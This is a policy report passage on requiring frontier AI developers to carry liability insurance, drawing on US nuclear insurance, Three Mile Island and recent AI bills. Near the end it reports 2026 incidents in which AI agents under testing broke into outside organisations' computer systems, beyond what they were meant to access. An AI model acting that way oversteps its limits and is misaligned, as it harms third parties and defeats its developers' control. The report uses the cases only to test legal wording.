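The refund is worth less than its face amount because the insurers keep the investment income earned on the reserve. This income is about half of what they earn from the risks they insure. Suppose an operator pays $987,000, of which $740,000 goes into the reserve, and ANI returns 92% of that after ten years. The operator gets back $681,000, which is $306,000 less than it paid. If it could have earned 5% a year on its money, the refund is worth only $418,000 when it pays the premium, so the cover costs about $569,000 in present value.

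The plan suits a risk with no loss record because customers eventually recover part of any overcharge, and the reserve is available to cover high losses. But the refund depends more on the industry's losses than on those of any one plant. A careful operator therefore shares the benefit of its low losses with the others, although this also gives it a reason to want its competitors to be careful.

### Three Mile Island

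In 1979, equipment faults, design problems and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown of one reactor at Three Mile Island. Very little radiation escaped, and the accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health. It remains the largest nuclear accident in the United States and the only significant one to lead to claims on nuclear liability insurance.

The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours after the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children living nearby to leave. They advanced money for food, lodging and travel and asked people to return whatever they did not spend, and people returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action over local residents' economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

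The insurers paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs, which was about half of the primary layer. According to the NRC, that layer was $140 million at the time, and the 1977 policy refers to the same amount. Arceneaux and colleagues give $160 million in one place, but explain elsewhere that the limit rose to that amount after the accident.

Cleaning up the reactor itself took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid for liability.

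### The rest of the claims record

Between 1957 and the end of 2018, ANI and its predecessors recorded 243 incidents that led or might have led to claims. Most claims under the Price-Anderson Act came from nuclear workers, or from people living near a plant who said that routine releases of radiation within the legal limits had harmed them or their property. Accidents accounted for a minority of the claims.

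ANI spent much more on lawyers and experts than on compensation. Investigating and defending claims cost it about $371 million, nearly two and a half times what it paid to claimants, which implies compensation of around $150 million. Ten class actions account for $291 million of the expenses. Excluding Three Mile Island and one other large case, expenses were nearly fifteen times compensation. In that other case, policyholders settled with hundreds of people against ANI's wishes.

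Spending on legal defence counts against the policy limit. If an operator has $500 million of cover and its insurer spends $100 million on lawyers, only $400 million is left for victims. ANI argues that this spending protects the fund from claims with no legal or scientific basis, and most of the class actions did fail. But a mandate for AI developers would have to specify whether legal costs reduce the required cover. Disputes over what caused a loss could make those costs large.

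Claims can also arrive very late. Some that ANI received in the 2010s concerned radiation exposure in the 1960s. A line of insurance may therefore look profitable for years before anyone knows its final cost.

### On-site cover and NEIL

The NRC requires operators to carry $1.06 billion of clean-up cover, which is about half the inflation-adjusted cost of the clean-up at Three Mile Island. That clean-up cost $973 million, or about $2.1 billion in 2019 dollars, using the price level that ANI's table implies for 1988, late in the work. An operator with only the required cover could therefore run out of insurance halfway through a similar clean-up.

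NEIL is now the only company selling property insurance for nuclear plants. ANI also sold it until the late 1990s.

There is no sign that a shortage of insurance has lowered the requirement below $1.06 billion in recent years. The NRC's 2025 account describes the requirement as a minimum of $1.06 billion and mentions no lower market figure. The owner of a closed reactor who asked to reduce its cover in 2016 also started from $1.06 billion. Both figures would have been wrong if NEIL had been offering less.

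This evidence is indirect and does not rule out a shortage when the rule was new, but it suggests that the fixed sum now sets the requirement. In that case the market test is a fallback if insurers withdraw, and nobody has shown how well it would work. The clean-up rule's long history is therefore weak evidence that a lesser-of formula can work when insurers offer very little cover.

### What premiums reveal about the chance of an accident

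Trout argues that nuclear insurers judged the risk better than the government did. He cites *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a study for the NRC on paying to dismantle old reactors. According to Trout, its analysis of premiums showed that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The official Rasmussen Report of 1975 had estimated one in 20,000. Trout adds that a 1992 NRC review of actual events showed that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

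If this is right, it matters a great deal for AI, because it would mean that insurers can price a rare disaster better than official experts, even without loss data. But a premium does not contain a probability that anyone can simply read off. The easiest method is to divide the premium by the policy limit. For a single reactor in 2019 this gives

$987,000 ÷ $450 million = 1 in 456

which looks very much like the 1981 result. But the calculation assumes that the whole premium pays for accidents and that every accident uses up the whole limit.

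Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers. If only the $740,000 in the reserve is available for claims, the implied chance is one in 608, or one in 304 if an accident uses half the limit, as Three Mile Island did. If ANI expects to return 62% of the reserve, its average, only $281,000 is left for claims, and the implied chance of a full loss is about one in 1,600. Some of that money also pays for claims unrelated to core damage, which would make the implied chance lower still.

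All these figures are well above the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000. At that rate, the expected cost of a full loss would be $22,500 a year, or about 2% of the premium. The price alone cannot show whether the insurers thought accidents much more likely than the government did, or whether most of the premium was for something else, such as other claims, expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty.

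The operating record does not clearly support the insurers' supposed estimate over the official one either. The United States has had roughly 100 reactors since the late 1980s, or about 4,000 reactor-years of operation. At a rate of one per 400 reactor-years, there should have been about ten accidents with serious core damage, but there were none. Including Three Mile Island and the earlier years gives one such accident at a large US plant in more than 4,000 reactor-years. That is about a tenth of the insurers' supposed rate and about five times the official one.

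One accident is too few to settle the matter, and plants became safer after 1979, so the insurers may have been closer to the truth about the reactors of their time. A review in 1992 also had far fewer accident-free years to count. Insurers were more cautious than the government, and an accident soon showed that some caution was justified, but this does not mean that they had measured the risk.

### How much of the premium pays for losses

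The loading is the part of a premium beyond the expected claims. It covers the insurer's expenses and profit, plus a margin in case the estimate of claims is wrong. The historical loading for nuclear liability looks very large. The nuclear industry paid $2.52 billion in premiums from 1957 to 2017. Compensation and legal costs up to 2018 came to roughly $520 million, or 21% of those premiums, with compensation alone making up about 6% of premiums.

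Trout notes that insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums, and that less than 40% suggests they are charging too much. After refunds, the nuclear insurers kept about $900 million of the premiums paid up to 2008. Claims and legal costs of $520 million are 58% of that, within the usual range. The comparison is rough because the two amounts cover slightly different periods, and it leaves out the investment income that the insurers kept.

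The record also contains no loss that used up a whole policy. A single loss of $450 million would have nearly doubled the insurers' total payments over six decades. Past payments are therefore a poor guide to how much of the premium is for expected losses, because the policy exists mainly for an event that has not happened.

### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics have long argued that the Price-Anderson Act subsidises nuclear power, because operators do not have to pay for damage above a fixed total. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) cites a 1990 article in *Contemporary Economic Policy* whose title describes the liability limit as a subsidy. The limit was $560 million from 1959 to 1982, and the insurers' original $60 million was about a tenth of that.

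The value of the subsidy is the chance of a very large accident multiplied by the damage above the cap. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage. US law would provide about $16.3 billion for an accident of that size, leaving at least $184 billion uncovered. The NRC's objectives for large releases of radiation give a rough guide to the chance of such an accident. If the chance were one in 100,000 per reactor per year, the subsidy would be worth about $1.8 million per reactor per year, which is more than the average premium. At one in a million, it would be worth about $184,000. Nobody can observe probabilities this small, so estimates of the subsidy can differ tenfold just because of the probability chosen.

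The Fukushima total also includes costs that the US scheme might not pay, such as replacing the electricity from idle plants and damage to reputations. Excluding these costs would reduce the gap, but the uninsured part would probably still be much larger than the insured part.

Supporters of the Act reply that it has cost taxpayers nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, says that the nuclear scheme has brought the government a modest net income and given private insurers the confidence to enter the market. But this income does not rule out a subsidy, because the government would profit in every year without a major accident even if its fees were too low to cover the expected cost of one.

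A better reply is that unlimited liability would not produce the money either. The owner of the Fukushima plant accepted no upper limit on the compensation it would pay, but it could pay only with support from the Japanese government, which issued bonds worth about $60 billion. The US scheme also had more non-government money available in 2019, $13.4 billion, than the schemes of the next ten countries combined. Nearly all of it would have come from the operators' retrospective premiums, and only $450 million from insurance.

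Some participants in a large emergency exercise in South Carolina in 2015 concluded that, in a severe accident, the compensation funds could run out before every kind of claimant received something. The NRC's draft plan for distributing the money gave priority to injury and property damage. It had no category for people whose homes lost value.

Other critics doubt that the retrospective layer would pay in full. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that deferring premiums until after an accident gave only an illusion of cover, and that the industry should build up its own compensation fund if insurers would not offer enough. The layer is much larger now, but operators still pay into it only after an accident.

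*Financial Insecurity* (Schlissel, Peterson and Biewald, 2002), a report for two campaign groups, pointed out that large corporations had placed more than 25 nuclear plants in separate limited liability companies. It warned that after an accident elsewhere, such a company might be unable to pay its share, and its parent could let it go bankrupt. The report also said that the NRC had no legal power to make a bankrupt operator pay.

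Operators must now show each year that they can pay the premiums they might owe, which partly addresses this criticism. ANI also promises to cover defaults, but only up to $30 million for one accident. In 2020 an operator could owe up to $137.6 million per reactor, so ANI's promise would not cover a full default on even one reactor.

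## Deciding who must insure, against which harms and under what law

US nuclear operators buy the insurance the law requires because they cannot run a plant without a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can revoke. Frontier AI developers need no licence to train or release a model, so a legislature that wants them to insure has to find another way to enforce the duty. It also has to decide which companies must buy insurance and which harms the policy must cover.

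### Existing laws and bills

No US federal or state law appears to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance or to prove that they could pay damages. Published descriptions of the main bills proposed by early November 2026 do not mention such a requirement either.

The state laws passed so far mostly concern disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Schweikert reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois lawmakers modelled SB 315 on these two laws and passed it in 2026. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, SB 315 also requires outside evaluation of models. Earlier drafts of the California and New York bills included that requirement, but lawmakers removed it.

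Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the *FRONTIER Act*, which would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The AI developer Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that covers testing, safety plans and outside evaluators. In California, State Senator Josh Becker wants developers to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

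Outside government, the Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* went further and argued that Anthropic and OpenAI should not sell shares to the public until Congress has set up licensing, liability and "financial backstops" for frontier AI.

California's rules for self-driving cars are a precedent. The state's Vehicle Code requires a company that tests these cars on public roads to have $5 million of insurance, a bond for the same amount or proof that it can pay claims itself. The state can enforce this easily because the company also needs a testing permit.

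### What could take the place of a licence

Congress could create a licence for training or running the most capable models and make insurance a condition of it. This would copy the nuclear rule most closely. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, but CSIS finds that US policy has since moved away from it and that only the more modest state bills have become law.

A narrower version would make insurance a condition of releasing a model. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, summarised in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have independent auditors check before release that developers meet federal safeguards. An agency could ask for a certificate of insurance then. But developers test and use their models internally for months before release, and a model can harm outsiders during that time.

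The federal government can already stop the use of some models. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar noncitizens from using two Anthropic models, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But export law probably would not let the government impose a condition about compensating Americans.

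Anthropic's draft bill would create a more general power to halt models, but it would be of little use here. Only the Department of Commerce could request a halt, and only a federal judge could order one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A lapsed insurance policy would not meet that test. Because the draft also bars every other federal agency from suspending a model, any insurance duty would need its own exception.

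A registration law is easier to pass than a licensing law. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers covered by the RAISE Act must register with New York State starting in November. A state could require proof of insurance on the registration form, but that requirement would only be enforceable if the state could punish a company that left that part blank.

The penalty for going uninsured is usually a fine, and current fines are too small. SB 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million per violation (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Suppose the required cover costs $20 million a year. If a year without insurance counts as one violation, a developer that pays the maximum fine instead of insuring saves $19 million. If each day counts as a separate violation, the fine could reach $365 million, far more than the policy costs.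 A drafter could avoid this problem by setting the fine at a multiple of the unpaid premium.

Other businesses can also enforce a duty to insure. Nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers that lack liability cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes how the United States and its European allies used this requirement in 2012. They cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply. A law could bar cloud companies from renting computing power to uninsured frontier developers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were. A ban on renting would not affect developers that own their data centres, as several of the largest do.

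Finally, a legislature could offer to cap the liability of developers that choose to insure. Under the federal SAFETY Act of 2002, a company that sells approved anti-terrorism technology must carry insurance, and its liability for a terrorist attack is capped at the amount of that insurance. CSIS suggests a similar scheme for AI. Developers might well join, since a firm limit on liability is valuable to them. But a developer that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely would have little reason to, and Trout argues for a mandate partly because such developers exist.

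The option closest to the nuclear rule requires a developer to insure when it starts training a model above a set size, and lets a court suspend the model's training and use if the developer is uninsured. Fines alone would work only if they were far larger than those in today's AI laws.

### What states and Congress may do

States have wide power over insurance and write most of the law on compensation for injuries. Massachusetts began requiring car insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. A state could pass a similar law for AI developers without waiting for Congress.

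A developer may be based outside the state, so the law needs some connection to the state in order to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would apply if the harm affected a resident, if people could use the model in the state, or if the developer regularly did business there. Annual AI sales of more than $25 million in the state would count as regular business. Developers would probably argue that a state insurance requirement violates the US Constitution by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states. Car insurance laws have survived for a century, but they apply to cars on the state's own roads.

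An insurance requirement in one large state could have national effects, because a policy bought to satisfy California would normally also pay claims from Texas. But if ten states each required $1 billion of cover, a developer might use the same $1 billion policy to satisfy all of them, and one catastrophe could use up the money that every one of those states was relying on.

Trout's scheme needs an act of Congress. A state can make only developers liable under its own law and cap what they owe, but it cannot stop a court in another state from applying different law to people injured there. An insurer that relied on one state's cap could therefore still face uncapped claims in the other 49.

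Congress could also stop states from acting by pre-empting their laws, that is, overriding them with federal law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with burdensome rules. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so these laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

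Whether a state insurance duty survives will depend heavily on the wording of any federal law. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators discussed barring states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. A clause that broad could easily end a state insurance duty. Anthropic's draft is narrower. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, a list that does not include insurance. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law, is narrower still. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

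Nuclear law shows that federal control of safety does not have to remove state liability. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that this did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under Oklahoma law against a company for exposing a worker to plutonium. A state defending an AI insurance requirement would probably describe it as a way to compensate victims and play down its effect on safety, although that effect is the better reason for having it.

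Congress could undermine an insurance duty by removing the liability itself. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill in 2025 that comes close to this. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, the bill would protect developers from many lawsuits if they disclosed how their models work, while the doctors, lawyers and engineers using the models would stay responsible for errors. If it became law, a developer's policy would pay for much less, and whoever drafts the insurance duty might have to require cover from those professionals.

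Any new federal rule is unlikely for now. Trump has said existing powers are enough, and Congress was out of session in early November 2026 because of the midterm elections.

### The European Union

The European Parliament has come closer to an insurance mandate than any US legislature. In October 2020 it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, and attached a draft regulation requiring them to carry liability insurance. The duty applied both to the business using a system and to the one supplying its data and continuing technical support, so it could cover a developer.

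The amounts were far too small for a catastrophe. The draft limited total compensation for all victims of the same operation of a system to €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. If one failure killed 100 people, their families would have received €20,000 each. Parliament was evidently thinking of accidents with machines such as delivery robots and had no reason to plan for today's general-purpose models.

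In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation, but it left compulsory insurance for a later review. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that the EU abandoned the directive in early 2025, so the review will not happen.

The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive sets no upper limit on compensation and does not require manufacturers to insure.

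Only individuals can claim under the EU directive. They can recover for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data used exclusively for work. If a model shut down a factory, the owner would have to rely on other national law. An EU insurance mandate tied to the directive would therefore leave out most business losses, which could be the largest share of losses in a cyber catastrophe.

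The EU has better means of enforcement. Its AI Act allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. EU lawmakers could add an insurance duty to this system without creating a licence, although nobody there appears to be proposing it.

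### Which companies must insure

Frontier AI laws identify developers mainly by the amount of computation they use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Most add a financial test. The table also shows how each text defines a catastrophe.

| Law or proposal | Computing power | Money | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Massachusetts S. 2630 | More than 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
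| Michigan H.B. 4668 | No threshold | More than $5 million on computing for one model, and more than $100 million on models over 12 months | 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | 10²⁵ operations, or official designation | None | No single threshold; a "serious incident" can be one death |
| Anthropic's proposals | "Very large models" | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in research spending | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
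| Future of Life Institute, strict liability bill | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |

These thresholds suit disclosure better than insurance. Lawmakers exempt companies with modest revenue because small companies may be less able to bear the burden of publishing safety plans. But smaller companies are also more likely to be judgment-proof. A $500 million revenue test covers the developers most able to pay damages from their own assets, but exempts a start-up that has spent $3 billion of investors' money on a powerful model and has sold nothing yet. The alternative test in Anthropic's proposals, based on research spending, is clearly better for insurance because it would cover that start-up.

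A threshold based on computing power is also hard to apply. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that only three models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, SB 53's strictest duties would apply to two companies, not including Anthropic. The count is probably too low, because developers often do not publish how much computing power they use. An insurance law should at least require developers to report it or to prove that they fall below the threshold.

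A fixed number also goes out of date as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. The EU therefore lets officials designate smaller models. California considered giving its attorney general a weaker version of that power, which would have needed new legislation each time, but dropped the idea. An insurance law that used designation would have to give companies time to comply, because finding an insurer may take longer than the few weeks a company needs to write a safety plan for a disclosure law.

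The law also has to address corporate structure, because an AI developer could train its models in a subsidiary with few assets, much as some owners of US nuclear plants put their plants into separate companies. The Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered* describes a bill that counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill covers any company with day-to-day managerial control over the model's development or release, but not passive investors.

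Other companies often modify a model after its developer releases it. Under the same bill, the original developer stays responsible unless it proves that someone else substantially altered the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) does not count as substantial alteration. An insurer covering the original developer would therefore also cover harm arising from the conduct of thousands of businesses it has never inspected.

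### Which harms the policy must cover

A liability policy pays only what the law makes the developer owe, so the liability rule largely determines what the policy is worth. Today that rule is mostly negligence, and US courts do not accept common industry practice as a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case that a tugboat owner lost because his boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A frontier developer could lose in the same way for omitting a cheap safeguard that its competitors also omit. Victims would still have to discover the omission and show that it caused their loss.

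Trout's 2024 proposal would change this for "Critical AI Occurrences". Legislators would define these by criteria such as the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (for example, a biological weapon) and whether the event affected critical infrastructure. Liability would be strict, but the developer could argue that victims wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their own losses.

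Making the developer the only liable party would mean that a hospital or bank using the model could not be sued for the same event. Trout relies on economic research finding that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that users can do less as models become more autonomous. Making only the developer liable also helps insurers, who would know that one event could lead to claims under only one policy. But some users can still do a great deal to prevent harm. A power company that gives an AI agent control of its grid without human supervision would escape liability for a decision that the developer might have warned against.

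The third part of the proposal is a cap on liability. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without one, and that a cap much above $200 billion would be unlikely to make developers more careful and would instead lead them to do less. He answers the objection that a cap is too generous by pointing out that bankruptcy already acts as one. If a developer has $20 billion, victims of a $100 billion disaster can collect at most $20 billion, and a $60 billion cap with matching insurance would triple that. This is a good answer only if the insurance exists, because with $2 billion of cover, the $60 billion cap would leave victims little better off than they are now.

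The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that also uses strict liability for catastrophes but has no stated cap. All the frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect full damages from any one of them. Users and smaller businesses would be exempt. The bill would add to existing claims rather than replace them, so insurers could face a strict liability claim and a negligence claim over the same event.

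A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers anyone would need to run or change it) would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version for five years. Victims could sue up to six years after discovering an injury. A model released in January 2027 could cause harm in late 2031 that victims discovered in 2033 and sued over in 2039. A law that required insurance only while the developer was selling the model would leave much of this period uncovered.

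The bill does not mention insurance. According to the summary, it would void contracts that force others to indemnify (reimburse) a frontier developer, which, read literally, could include liability insurance. The institute's product liability bill avoids this problem by voiding only promises from companies in the model's "value chain", such as distributors and users. A drafter who adds a duty to insure and keeps the broader wording should expressly exempt insurers.

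That product liability bill sets no minimum amount of harm. It would treat frontier models as products and developers as manufacturers, and victims would have to prove that the model was defective. Courts would consider whether people could monitor and stop the model, how well the developer protected it from theft and misuse, and how thoroughly and independently the developer tested it. Developers would have to keep records of all this for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, a court could assume that the missing records were unfavorable to the developer. The records would also be very useful to an insurer judging the risk.

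By contrast, under Illinois SB 3444, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, according to the official summary (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The developer could also satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that critical harms included events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage.

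The bill does not seem to have got past committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists its referral to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on 18 February as the last step, and experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass. OpenAI had testified in favour, but in May it told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, a disclosure bill that the legislature later passed.

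To see how these rules change what an insurer pays, suppose a developer has a $2 billion policy with no deductible and no relevant exclusions. Its model causes a company to lose $40 million in one case and causes an $8 billion catastrophe in another.

| Liability rule | What victims must prove | Payment on the $40 million loss | Payment on the $8 billion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness and cause | $40 million if they prove both | $2 billion if they prove both |
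| Future of Life Institute, product liability | A defect and cause | $40 million if they prove both | $2 billion if they prove both |
| Future of Life Institute, strict liability | Cause, for catastrophic harm only | The same as under existing law | $2 billion if they prove cause |
| Trout's proposal | Cause, for Critical AI Occurrences only | $40 million if the event could easily have been catastrophic; otherwise the same as under existing law | $2 billion if they prove cause |
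| Illinois SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness, and cause, for critical harms | The same as under existing law | Nothing, unless they prove recklessness |

The choice between strict liability and negligence also affects the premium. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, victims can prove its cause 80% of the time, and can also prove carelessness in 40% of those cases. The insurer expects to pay 1% × 80% × $2 billion, or $16 million a year, under strict liability, but only 40% of that, or $6.4 million, under negligence. The developer is equally safe in both cases, but the premium under negligence reflects much less of the harm.

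A law like SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability for catastrophes to those they caused intentionally or recklessly, would make compulsory catastrophe insurance almost worthless. Liability policies normally exclude harm that the policyholder intended, so the insurer would cover only reckless conduct. Even if a developer held a $2 billion policy as required, victims of an ordinary careless mistake would receive nothing.

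Legislators might also want the policy to cover harm to individuals. SB 3261, an Illinois bill that Anthropic supported, would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*, a survey by insurance lawyers, describes a Michigan bill that would let children and their guardians sue over dangerous chatbots. Such claims are much more frequent than catastrophes, and existing business policies may already cover some of them. If a mandate covered both under one limit, ordinary lawsuits could use up money meant for disaster victims.

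### Testing the wording on the incidents of 2026

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks without constant human supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Also in July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In these cases, the agents went beyond the systems the companies meant them to use.

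These incidents are simpler than many AI injuries because the developer was also running the model. No customer had misused it, and the developer had the records of what the agents did. A victim suing for negligence could argue that a company testing an agent's ability to break into computers should have expected it to try and should have isolated it properly.

The claim might still fail because of the type of loss. The victims' main costs would have been investigating the break-in, repairing their systems and handling any interruption to their business. US courts often refuse to compensate financial losses in negligence cases when nobody was injured and no property was damaged, and they disagree about whether computer data counts as property. So even if a developer's carelessness caused the loss, the developer, and therefore its insurer, might owe little or nothing.

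The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer or knowingly damage it. A developer whose agent escaped from a test could argue that it did neither. In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions.

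Under that bill, it would be easy to show that a developer knew what its agent could do, since the developer was testing that ability. The parties would dispute whether its precautions were reasonable. The bill also includes criminal penalties, which liability insurance would not normally pay.

None of these incidents would have met a $1 billion damage threshold. The law firm Baker Botts concluded from the developers' disclosed reports that none had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Their actual cost is unclear, but if each of the four organisations had lost $10 million, the total would have been 4% of the threshold.

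The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would probably not have applied either, unless a court decided that one of the organisations was critical infrastructure. But its threshold can also apply to total harm over 12 months. If agents based on one model broke into 10,000 businesses in a year and each business lost $100,000 of property, the total would reach $1 billion. An insurer might not know until the end of the year whether its customer was strictly liable for the first break-in.

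The EU's Product Liability Directive would not have helped, because the victims were organisations and the agents were being tested. A duty to insure that began only on release could also have missed the incidents, since they happened during testing.

Only Trout's definition might have included them, because it covers events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. The developer would then have been strictly liable for the actual damage, however small. This definition would give insurers claims to learn from before a disaster. But people will disagree about how close an event came to catastrophe, and a policy whose trigger depends on that judgement is hard to price.

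The nuclear scheme has a similar test, which even the most serious accident in the history of US nuclear power did not meet. In 1980 the NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the rule that waives operators' defences did not apply.

A drafter could avoid the problem by separating liability from the catastrophe threshold. The developer would be strictly liable whenever its model left the developer's control and harmed an outsider, and the law would expressly define harm to include the cost of investigating and repairing computer systems. The policy would start paying once losses exceeded the deductible. The $1 billion figure would determine only when a cap or public money applied, so nobody would have to measure a disaster's size before deciding whether victims could claim.

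## Setting the required amount when the market offers little

The nuclear and space-launch rules base the required amount of insurance partly on what insurers will sell. As of late 2026, insurers offer frontier AI developers very little coverage. Specialist AI insurers offer limits of $25 million to $50 million, and the one large policy that press reports attribute to a developer is worth at most $300 million. If a law required the lesser of a fixed sum and the coverage available on the market, the available coverage would therefore determine the requirement, and how the law measured that coverage would matter more than the fixed sum.

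### Policies that might already pay

Trout identifies three kinds of ordinary business policy that might pay when a model causes harm. Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if a carelessly built AI agent gave a customer wrong information, introduced a bug into code or made a payment that broke a contract. General liability insurance covers bodily injury and damage to physical property, so it might pay if a model built into a machine hurt someone. A few cyber policies might pay if an agent created a security hole or made a data breach worse, though he calls this unusual.

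These policies leave gaps. Suppose an AI agent that maintains a water company's computers opens a security hole, a criminal uses the hole to tamper with the treatment plant, and hundreds of people fall ill. Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, relaying a CNBC report, notes that cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage. The general liability policy covers injury but may exclude anything that began with a computer intrusion. The errors and omissions policy may exclude injury too, so a developer with all three policies could still have no cover for the illnesses.

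Few policies mention AI, but their general wording may cover AI losses that nobody considered when setting the premium. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, so silent cover can be worth a good deal to policyholders, and insurers have a reason to end it. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, classed more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as silent.

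### The exclusions introduced for 2026

The Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use. Its generative AI exclusion for general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for their own AI exclusions that year, and CSIS cites reporting from April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

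An insurer may file an exclusion without using it. AIG, one of the largest US insurers, obtained the right to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of exclusions as limited so far. The filings still let insurers withdraw cover as soon as the next renewal, without asking a regulator again.

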